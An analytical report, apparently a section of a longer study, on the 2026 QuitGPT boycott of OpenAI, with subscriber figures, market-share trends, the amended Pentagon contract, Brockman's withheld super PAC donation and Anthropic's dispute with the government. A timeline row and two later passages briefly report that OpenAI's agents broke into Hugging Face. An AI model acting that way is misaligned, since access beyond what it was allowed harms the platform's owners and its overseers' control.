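People who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude behaved differently. By June, 24.7% of them had kept only Claude, while 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT. This fits Bregman's idea that people leave when leaving is easy, because they already knew how to use Claude. But it fits just as well with their finding Claude more useful. They were about 6% of the sample, so even if politics had caused the whole difference in retention between them and the rest, it would have added less than half a percentage point to ChatGPT's overall losses.

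### What the cancellations were worth

If 200,000 people cancelled the $20-a-month Plus plan and stayed away for a full year, OpenAI would lose $48 million, about a quarter of 1% of its annual revenue. If they all came back after three months, it would lose $12 million. Anyone who cancelled the $8-a-month Go plan instead would cost OpenAI less than half as much as a Plus subscriber who stayed away for the same time.

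The organisers say that these cancellations reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. To get from one figure to the other, they must have valued each dollar of yearly revenue at about $31:

$1,500 million ÷ $48 million = 31.25

This is more cautious than Galloway's ratio of 42, which would have produced about $2 billion. But both calculations assume that customers who leave never return, and OpenAI had no daily share price that could fall in response. It had also just announced $110 billion of new investment. The organisers' figure is best read as an estimate of what the lost revenue would be worth to an investor, not as an observed loss.

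Even on those terms, $1.5 billion is less than 0.2% of the $850 billion valuation that Galloway used. OpenAI's executives could have noticed the cancellations and worried that more would follow, but a loss that small would not by itself have put the company in financial trouble.

### ChatGPT's users through 2026

Worldwide, ChatGPT grew slowly after the boycott began and then quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Paying users |
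|---|---|---|
| February | More than 900 million | More than 50 million consumers and 9 million business users |
| Late July | Almost 1 billion | – |
| Early November | 1.2 billion | – |
| Early December | More than 1.2 billion | More than 100 million |

The July figure comes from Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (2026), which cites The Information and adds that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users seven months earlier. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises an interview in which a ChatGPT product manager said that it had gained 200 million weekly users in two months. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relays the December totals from Bloomberg. It isn't clear whether the 100 million paying users include businesses, so the number of paying users rose by between 70% and 100%. Some new subscribers may also be on cheaper plans, in which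 case revenue grew by less than the number of subscribers.

ChatGPT's growth was disappointing OpenAI before QuitGPT existed. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The boycott therefore may not explain the slow spring and summer that followed, when ChatGPT added only about 100 million weekly users in five months.

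ChatGPT's share of the market had been falling for a long time too. The drop from 69% to 45% that Bregman mentioned came before QuitGPT began. Fortune dates it to the year ending in January 2026, using figures from Apptopia, another firm that tracks apps. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) continues the series for the United States:

| US chatbot apps | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 38.1% |
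| Claude | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemini | About 25% | About 25% |

ChatGPT's share fell by about 2.0 percentage points a month during 2025 and 2.4 a month from January to April 2026, so the decline sped up only a little. Its April share would have been 39.3% if it had kept losing two points a month, or 40.8% if it had kept losing the same proportion of its share each month. The actual figure was one to three points lower. That gap is a rough measure of the combined effect of everything new in those months, including the boycott, the Super Bowl commercials and Anthropic's new products. It assumes the old trend would have continued, which was also the weak point of the straight-line estimate for Tesla.

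The main beneficiary did change, from Gemini, which gained more than ten points during 2025, to Claude, which accounted for nearly all the growth in early 2026. Americans who were going to leave ChatGPT anyway may have chosen Claude because of the Pentagon dispute. If so, politics influenced where they went more than whether they left.

ChatGPT's share can fall even if it loses no users, because the share also shrinks when people add a second app. For example, if 100 people use ChatGPT and 100 use other chatbots, ChatGPT has a 50% share. If 20 of its users also start using Claude, its share falls to 45%.

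ChatGPT probably lost some daily users in the United States. Apptopia found that only Gemini and Claude had grown consistently in 2026. Because ChatGPT's share had shrunk, the market would have had to grow by 19% since January for ChatGPT to keep the same number of daily users, but daily use of all the chatbot apps together was only 3.8% higher in April than in February.

Growth in other countries can hide a loss like that. Sensor Tower (2026) found that ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May, two months after its share of the worldwide audience first fell below half. Hale (2026) reports in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that the share had dropped to 46.4% by the end of May. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives ChatGPT 1.1 billion monthly users and Claude 245 million. That gap is much narrower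 than the one on phones in March, mostly because these figures include website users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes ChatGPT's users as increasingly spread around the world. Most users outside the United States have less reason than Americans to care who pays for American elections, so the American figures better show the boycott's effect.

### Other reasons to leave

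Better rivals are the main alternative explanation for why people left, and their effect is hard to separate from the boycott's because the two worked together. Someone angry about the Pentagon deal had more good chatbots to switch to than they would have had in 2024. Someone already thinking of trying Claude for its programming tools may have done so on the weekend when many people were talking about it. Either person might have stayed without the campaign, even though neither left purely for political reasons.

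From the summer onwards, security incidents involving OpenAI's agents gave people a reason unrelated to Trump to distrust the company, and in September Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI on safety grounds. Anyone who left in the autumn could have been responding to Marcus, to QuitGPT or to news of the incidents. The incidents did not noticeably reduce ChatGPT's worldwide audience, which had its fastest reported growth of the year in the two months before November.

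### The figures that would settle it

OpenAI probably already has the most important evidence, in the answers people give when they cancel. Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer, cancelled his $20 subscription in February because of Brockman's donation. Futurism reports that when OpenAI then asked in a survey what it could do to keep him, he wrote "Don't support the fascist regime". If OpenAI sorted such answers by reason and by week, it could see how many people mentioned Trump, the Pentagon, the price or a better product. Some people skip the survey or give only one of several reasons, but the change after 28 February would still be informative.

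The other missing figure is how many of those who cancelled were paying again within 90 days, which receipts can show. *10.2% of Canva Subscribers Also Paid for ChatGPT*, a page of short findings from YipitData, covers people who cancelled YouTube TV while some of its channels were unavailable. Of these, 10.3% joined a rival within 90 days, against 5.0% in a comparison group from the year before, and 49.2% later restarted YouTube TV. The same calculation for people who cancelled ChatGPT in March would show how many switched and how many only took a break. YouTube TV's customers could return when the channels came back, but OpenAI hasn't met QuitGPT's demands, so a high rate of return to ChatGPT would suggest that people had lost interest in the boycott.

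Apptopia's data give some reason to expect that some people who left ChatGPT will return. About a quarter of Americans who have stopped using AI apps start again each month. If that rate held steady, 58% would be back after three months (1 − 0.75³ = 0.58). But most return as occasional users, and the figure covers only people who had given up chatbots altogether. It would exclude people who moved to Claude, who have less reason to come back.

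Researchers could also borrow the method that Gillingham and colleagues used for Tesla and compare cancellations in Democratic and Republican counties before and after the deal. A better rival should increase cancellations in both, while a boycott over donations to Trump should increase them mostly in Democratic counties.

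## What OpenAI and its president changed, and who brought it about

By December 2026 OpenAI and Greg Brockman had each partly done what QuitGPT asked. OpenAI tightened its Pentagon contract three days after agreeing to it, and Brockman stopped giving to Leading the Future halfway through a $50 million pledge. Neither he nor any other OpenAI executive is known to have promised to stop donating to Trump. Departing customers may have contributed to the new contract wording, but OpenAI's employees probably influenced Brockman's decision more than customers did.

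### The contract OpenAI agreed to in February

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the main clauses, which allow the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", subject to its operational requirements and safety procedures. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. This clause would not stop the department from using the models in a weapon that it decided needed no human control.

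The original wording on surveillance was vaguer. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not specify how much monitoring was acceptable or whether records bought from a data broker counted as private.

OpenAI argued that the contract was only one of several protections. It said the models would run in the cloud rather than on devices such as drones, its own safety software would stay in place, and its engineers would stay involved. It could also end the contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI concluded that nobody could use its models to power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need to carry the model on board. This argument is more convincing for a drone that loses contact with its base than for one that stays connected. A model in a data centre could also suggest targets for a person to approve. The clause doesn't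 prevent this, and QuitGPT's demand, which refers to "lethal autonomous weapons", may not cover it either.

### The amendment of 2 March

Sam Altman spent the weekend after the deal answering questions about it on X, and admitted that the "optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). On Monday OpenAI announced two additions to the contract. Under the first, its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The second addition closed a gap, because US agencies can buy some records that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

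Altman also said the Pentagon had promised that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). OpenAI named the National Security Agency as an example and said serving such agencies would require a new agreement. But neither of the two added sentences mentions intelligence agencies, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of that promise.

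Some people who have studied the new wording consider it a large improvement, while others think it has enough loopholes to make little practical difference. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could permit surveillance that targets foreigners but also picks up Americans. The first addition also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that it still allows any lawful monitoring.

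OpenAI published no new wording on weapons. It says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and weapons as they stood when it was signed, so the government can't loosen the terms by changing those laws and policies later. In the published clauses, though, only the department's directive on autonomous weapons has a date showing which version applies.

The amendment counts as a concession on surveillance because OpenAI replaced a vague limit with an explicit prohibition. The change did not satisfy QuitGPT, whose organisers in May repeated their demands on both surveillance and weapons. OpenAI says it can check compliance itself, partly with programs that look for forbidden uses, but no outsider can see the results.

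### Who got the contract changed

Altman explained the amendment in an internal memo that he also shared on social media. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said he had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies.

Altman admitted on Monday night that the deal was "sloppy", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*, so the demonstration outside OpenAI's headquarters on Tuesday can't have caused the change. But Americans had been uninstalling ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate since Saturday, and OpenAI would have seen this in its figures. Employees were unhappy as well. In *Raving Against the Machine*, QuitGPT's organisers credit both "public pressure and internal employee pressure" with influencing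 companies like OpenAI, and say that Altman later told a staff meeting he had handled the deal badly.

Customers, employees and reporters all complained within the same three days, so their effects are as hard to separate as they were at Disney. Anthropic's refusal probably added to the pressure, because it had made domestic surveillance front-page news just before OpenAI published a vague clause on the subject.

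OpenAI also seems to have lost very little through the amendment. By its own account, the department had agreed throughout the talks not to use the models for domestic surveillance. If so, Altman was asking the Pentagon to write down something it already accepted, and he didn't have to give up the contract or any of the money.

### The unpaid half of a $50 million pledge

Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future when it was founded in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that it would follow the approach to regulation taken by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Brockman and his wife gave to Leading the Future and to MAGA Inc. that autumn. Before then, his largest federal donation had been $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is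 Emerging*. His record of giving is so short that it is hard to predict how much he would have given if nobody had objected.

The super PAC Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give another $25 million in 2026. In February it told The New York Times that the money should arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had not arrived by then, or by the end of June. The super PAC took in a similar amount, $25.2 million, between January and March, according to its filing with the Federal Election Commission (Leading the Future, 2026), but that money must have come from other donors.

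The order of events matters for working out why Brockman stopped:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | QuitGPT begins; Leading the Future says the second $25 million is coming; some OpenAI employees complain about the super PAC |
| 27 February to 2 March | OpenAI agrees to the Pentagon deal and amends it; uninstalls surge |
| 31 March | The first quarter ends without the payment |
| May | Employees question OpenAI's head of global affairs about the super PAC |
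| 1 June | OpenAI publishes a statement distancing itself from outside political groups |
| 11 June | Brockman tells staff that he has "no plans to donate more at this time" |
| July | Reporters reveal that employees have funded a rival super PAC; OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 10 August | Students occupy the lobby of the building where OpenAI has its lobbying office |
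| 30 September | The New York Times reports Brockman's decision |

### What employees objected to

Employees brought up the super PAC with OpenAI's global affairs team in the spring, and in May they had a tense meeting with the team's head, Chris Lehane. One employee described the meeting to the news site Transformer. Its article, *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, reports that staff wanted the company to explain how it was connected to the super PAC. They were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability.

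Leading the Future's methods gave them more to complain about. Obsolete, a newsletter by Garrison Lovely, who later reported on the staff messages, describes several of these methods. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the super PAC, was behind a campaign in which marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Journalists and the watchdog group the Midas Project also connected the nonprofit to two anonymous X accounts that pretended to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. The one posing as an AI critic had posted a picture of an assault rifle. Build American AI said an outside vendor had run anonymous accounts of this kind.

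The internal OpenAI Slack messages that Lovely obtained are mainly about staff, the company's reputation and hiring, including a fear of losing researchers to Anthropic. A researcher who disliked Brockman's political spending could find similar work at Anthropic, which was backing the other side of the argument over regulation. Lovely argues in Obsolete that AI researchers have a lot of power over their employers because so few people can do their work.

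Some employees spent their own money opposing Brockman. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven of them gave more than $215,000, an average of about $31,000 each, to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want stricter safety rules for AI companies. Their combined donations were less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given Leading the Future. In July, Guardrails Alliance had nearly $400,000 in the bank and Leading the Future had about $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

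News of these gifts came out a month after Brockman's message to staff, so embarrassment over the news can't have prompted the message. The gifts are better evidence of how strongly some of his colleagues felt.

### OpenAI's June statement

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for employees on 1 June, the day the company published it. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI repeated that the Brockmans' donations were personal, said the company itself had not given money to any candidate or campaign, and added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also criticised astroturfing, in which a paid campaign poses as a spontaneous public one.

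The statement contained no promise about what executives would do with their own money. OpenAI said its employees were free to donate as they liked, so the statement was not a concession to QuitGPT, which wanted executives to stop donating.

Some employees welcomed the statement, though. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, said employees could now show the statement to congressional staff.

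The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of lying about its role in creating the super PAC, Leading the Future. Lehane had advised on setting it up, and neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied to Transformer that he had picked one of its two leaders. OpenAI said he was not currently involved.

Transformer also had text messages in which Nathan Leamer, who ran Build American AI, wrote that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money. Leamer may have been using the company's name for its president, since he also wrote that Leading the Future paid for his group and Brockman was one of its largest donors. If so, someone who worked with the super PAC thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, told OpenAI employees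 that congressional offices also often described what Leading the Future wanted as what "OpenAI wants".

OpenAI also changed its positions on legislation. After employees said they were disappointed about the Illinois liability bill, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stricter bill that requires outside audits of AI developers. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who has often criticised the company, was pleasantly surprised. By September OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, which Lehane set out in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

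These positions on legislation are not among QuitGPT's formal demands, so they don't count as concessions to the boycott, although its organisers had criticised the industry for seeking legal immunity. They put Brockman in an awkward position. In the weeks before his message, OpenAI suggested that New York's RAISE Act could be a model for federal law, while a super PAC he had funded was spending millions to keep Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, out of Congress.

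### Why Brockman stopped

On 11 June Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". According to Yildirim, he added that he had been thinking hard about how to "turn the ship". He then said he had no plans to give more.

The message doesn't mention subscribers, but that alone is weak evidence, as it was with Kalanick's email at Uber. Brockman's silence to everyone else is stronger evidence, because someone trying to win back subscribers would surely have announced that he had stopped donating. The public learned of it only from a newspaper report more than three months later, so until then it could not have brought back customers who had cancelled over his donations.

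What Brockman stopped also matches the employees' complaints better than QuitGPT's. Employees were mainly upset about Leading the Future and its fight against AI regulation. QuitGPT began with the donation to MAGA Inc., and Brockman promised nothing about that in his message.

The timing doesn't rule out some influence from customers. Leading the Future expected the money by the end of March, soon after the surge in uninstalls, and the Brockmans missed that date, so they may have been having second thoughts before the staff meeting in May. But employees had already complained in February, and the couple could have missed the date for some unrelated reason.

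One of Lovely's sources says that Brockman had doubts about the campaign against Bores. He had also told an interviewer in May that he didn't agree with all of the super PAC's spending decisions. The fight over Bores became the most expensive of the year for the AI super PACs. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million in his favour, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary later in June, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. A friend of Brockman's might prefer to say that he changed his mind on principle than that his staff pushed him into it. Both could be true, since giving in to his staff would have been easier if he already disliked how the group was using his money.

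Brockman told staff of his decision in June, two months before the students' sit-in. The security incidents in July and much of QuitGPT's work against the super PAC came later, so they cannot have been the reason for it, though they may have discouraged him from changing his mind again.

A broader change in public opinion is another possible cause. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told Sledge that the PACs had realised how unpopular AI was. By late October Leading the Future was "hemorrhaging donors", according to *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (Cedar News, 2026), a short repost that doesn't name the donors. If donors from companies that nobody was boycotting also left, Brockman might have stopped donating even without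 QuitGPT.

QuitGPT may also have contributed to that change. It says on its *Bleeding the Future* page that it brought together more than 50 groups, including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement, to ask politicians to refuse the super PAC's support. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Greg Casar were among those who signed. In September about 100 Democratic campaign staffers made a similar request to their party's leaders. Politicians who refuse a super PAC's help make it less useful to its donors, an effect similar to the one McDonnell and Werner found for corporate donations. But this pressure was most visible after June, so it better explains why donors stayed away than why Brockman stopped.

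Guardrails Alliance credited Brockman's reversal to pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. The group isn't neutral, but it is probably right, and the inside pressure probably mattered more. Much of the outside pressure came from journalists and watchdogs who had exposed the super PAC's methods. QuitGPT helped make Brockman's donations notorious, and some employees may have heard about them that way, but the reported messages don't show that the boycott itself worried him.

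His decision counts as a concession, since he withheld $25 million from the kind of super PAC that QuitGPT wanted OpenAI's executives to stop funding. But it may have made little difference to the elections. Leading the Future had $51 million at the end of March and still had just over $20 million after the November vote, so a lack of money was not its main constraint.

### What stayed the same

| What QuitGPT demanded | What had happened by early December 2026 |
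|---|---|
| Executives stop all donations to Trump | No reported promise |
| Executives stop all donations to technology-industry super PACs | Brockman withheld $25 million from Leading the Future but did not rule out giving again |
| OpenAI refuses to allow mass surveillance of Americans | OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance to its Pentagon contract |
| OpenAI refuses to allow lethal autonomous weapons | No published change to the original clause |
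| Someone verifies that OpenAI has met the demands | No outside verification |

No further donations by the Brockmans to MAGA Inc. or Leading the Future have been reported. This doesn't prove that they have stopped, because the reports super PACs filed in early December only cover the period up to late November, and the public won't see any later donations until the end of January.

Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but he didn't commit himself or his colleagues to ending it. OpenAI still supplies the military's classified network, the tie to the administration that most angered QuitGPT's supporters in March. When it amended the contract, it said it would join a Pentagon working group with other AI companies. It also continues to seek influence elsewhere by backing a new group that will try to prevent local bans on data centres.

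### Evidence that could settle the cause

The most useful evidence would be the Brockmans' correspondence with Leading the Future between February and June. If they told the super PAC in early March that the money would be late, the boycott and the anger over the Pentagon deal become more likely causes. If in April they still meant to pay and they changed their minds after the May meeting, employees are the obvious explanation.

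OpenAI's hiring records would help show whether the fear of losing researchers was justified. The company presumably knows how many people turned down its offers or left for Anthropic that spring, and some of them will have said why. It would also help to know whether Brockman saw the answers from OpenAI's cancellation surveys. If he didn't, lost customers could have influenced him only through colleagues or the news.

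## How exposed AI companies are to consumer pressure

Consumer chatbot subscriptions bring in roughly half of OpenAI's revenue, at most about a fifth of Anthropic's and only a small part of Google's. OpenAI is therefore more vulnerable to a consumer boycott than either rival. But Anthropic says its dispute with the US government has cost it billions of dollars, far more than QuitGPT claims to have cost OpenAI.

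### Who pays for the chatbots

OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, when its revenue was about $20 billion a year. If they all paid $20 a month, they brought in $12 billion a year, or 60% of the total. If a third of them were on the $8 Go plan and the rest paid $20, they brought in $9.6 billion, or 48%.

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which account for about 80% of its revenue according to *Anthropic*, an analyst note from the research firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. If that is a yearly figure, each of them brings in at least as much as about 417 people on a $20-a-month plan. By May, the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion, according to Quartz (2026).

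Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. A boycott of Gemini as large as the one QuitGPT claims against ChatGPT would hardly show in its accounts:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Alphabet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | About $20 billion (early 2026) | $47 billion (rate in May 2026) | About $400 billion (2025) |
| Largest source | Probably consumer subscriptions | Businesses | Advertising |
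| Revenue lost if 200,000 people cancel a $20-a-month plan for a year | 0.24% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

Businesses are harder to recruit for a political boycott than individuals, because the person who chooses the software is spending an employer's money and has to defend the choice on price and quality. QuitGPT tries to reach this kind of customer through university petitions.

The government is a small customer by comparison. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited a $200 million contract to develop AI for national security, according to Marketing AI Institute. Particle News puts the company's annualized revenue in February at roughly $14 billion, so the contract would have been about 1.4% of revenue even if it were all paid in one year.

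### The cost of changing chatbots

Someone who leaves ChatGPT mainly loses the notes it keeps about their work and preferences, called its memory, which save them from having to explain these again. Anthropic has made the notes easy to move. The user pastes a prepared request into the old chatbot, which lists what it has stored, and then pastes the list into Claude. The same method would work for moving back to ChatGPT, so it makes a boycott easier to join but doesn't discourage users from returning.

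Switching is more work for a large organisation, which may have built a model into its own software and has to test the replacement. The Pentagon's experience with Claude shows how long this can take even when the customer badly wants to leave. On 6 March it ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. In mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work (Fortune, 2026). In September it was still preparing to move the last classified work by October (Vincent, 2026). A company that merely disapproved of an executive's donations would be unlikely to go to that much trouble.

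Customers care about having the newest model. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Many of those customers were probably upgrading from an older Claude model, so the figure doesn't show how many would switch companies. But it suggests that Anthropic could lose them if its next model disappoints.

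### What a free user is worth

More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, and each of them costs OpenAI money to serve. When one leaves, OpenAI saves on computing but loses advertising revenue and the chance that the person would have subscribed later. If *a* is a year's advertising revenue from that user, *s* the chance that they would have bought a $20 plan for a year, and *c* the yearly cost of serving them, OpenAI loses

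a + 240s − c

Suppose a free user brings in $5 from advertising and costs $10 in computing (both numbers are invented), and a subscription would add $240. If one free user in 20 would have subscribed, each departure costs OpenAI $7 on average. If only one in 100 would have, each departure saves it $2.60. In this example, a free user is worth keeping if the chance of a subscription is above about 2%.

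The real chance may well be higher than that. In February about 5.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users were consumer subscribers, or about 6.6% with paying business users included. By December about 8% were paying, so many free users had probably started to pay. Free users should also become more valuable as OpenAI sells more advertising. A free user who deletes the app in protest probably costs OpenAI something, but far less than the $240 a year it gets from a Plus subscriber.

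### Researchers who can leave

AI companies need their researchers more than they need any particular group of subscribers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Uber's engineers had similar leverage over Kalanick, but AI researchers have more, because few people can train a leading AI model and several rich companies are trying to hire them.

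Axios reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First PAC, which supports stricter AI rules. A campaign that wants such rules therefore has allies inside all three companies.

Staff don't necessarily share a boycott's aims, though. In September an Anthropic researcher quit and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. The researcher was warning about AI itself, and someone with that fear might not care much who pays for Trump's campaigns. OpenAI's employees were most useful to QuitGPT when both objected to the same super PAC.

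### Share listings and who controls the votes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed the first day 17% above the offer price, the Associated Press reported. Within a week they had fallen below the offer price, according to Fortune. King found that a boycott announcement lowered a company's shares by about half a percent on average, which is too small to detect among swings of that size. A boycott that slowed growth would be easier to see in quarterly results, once investors have several years of them to compare.

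Even worried shareholders could do little at Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. The trust is supposed to balance profit against the public interest, so it might listen to critics whom investors would ignore, but customers have no say in whom it appoints. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold a majority of the votes in Alphabet.

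OpenAI has no founder with that kind of control. It has filed confidentially for a listing, so its prospectus isn't public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the listing is now expected in 2027. The prospectus could be valuable to anyone studying QuitGPT, because Uber disclosed its customer losses from DeleteUber in its own prospectus, and OpenAI's lawyers will have to decide whether investors need a similar disclosure.

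Anthropic's prospectus contains about 94 pages of risks, and the political ones mostly concern the government. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company expects its views on AI to keep attracting criticism from "influential political figures", and lists investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment over contracts or staff visas as possible results. Another company's prospectus, which covers Musk's chatbot Grok, warned that the sexual or exploitative images Grok can create might cause a "user or advertiser backlash", according to Gizmodo.

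Lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so a long list is weak evidence that any particular risk is likely. But Anthropic had already experienced the conflict it listed as a risk.

### What Anthropic refused and what it cost

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but it still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop the prohibitions, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows an appeals court's account of the dispute.

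According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The administration found another supplier, and Trump also told every federal agency to drop Anthropic. Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws and told military contractors not to do business with it. That last order was potentially the most damaging, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and have important deals with Anthropic.

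Anthropic sued, with mixed results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

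On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request, arguing that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when he wrote on 20 November.

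The administration has other ways to pressure Anthropic. In June it placed an export control on the company, which sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. The control has since ended, but the prospectus lists its return as a risk and also mentions an FTC inquiry.

Most of the billions that Anthropic says it has lost must come from customers other than the Pentagon, whose contract was worth only $200 million. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that, however the court cases end, the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company that sells to the military has a good reason to avoid Claude even if it agrees with Amodei. The government can therefore cause something like a boycott among businesses without persuading any of them that Anthropic did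 wrong.

### Whether new customers made up for the loss

Claude led ChatGPT in downloads for only a few days in March, but in April its share of daily chatbot use in the United States was still far above its January level, so many of the new users seem to have stayed for at least a month. Claude still didn't become as popular with consumers as ChatGPT. In June, MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quoted Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott, who thought Claude had a solid base among businesses but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

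Anthropic's revenue still grew about fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, 45% more than in the second. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

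People who left ChatGPT in protest can explain very little of Anthropic's revenue growth. If all 200,000 subscribers QuitGPT claims had bought Claude's $20-a-month plan, they would have added $48 million a year. That is about 0.15% of the roughly $33 billion by which Anthropic's annualized revenue rose between February and May. It would also cover less than 5% of the more than $1 billion Anthropic says it lost.

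Anthropic had a reason to estimate its losses high, because it was trying to show in court that the government had harmed it. But even a loss of several billion dollars would be much smaller than its growth. It could bear the losses from defying the Pentagon because businesses wanted its models, and it might have grown faster if the Pentagon had left it alone. Some businesses may have admired the refusal, but the revenue figures don't distinguish them from those that just wanted a good model for programming.

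Anthropic's growth was much slower in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic's position on surveillance and weapons had not changed since the spring, so that position doesn't seem to have protected the company when people preferred the alternatives.

Anthropic's experience would encourage few other companies to refuse the Pentagon. A rival that did so could expect to gain a modest number of subscribers and face a long fight with the government, and it couldn't assume that its revenue would grow 14-fold in the meantime, as Anthropic's did. On these numbers, the administration was a much greater threat to an AI company than its customers were.

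### Whether moving customers changes the industry

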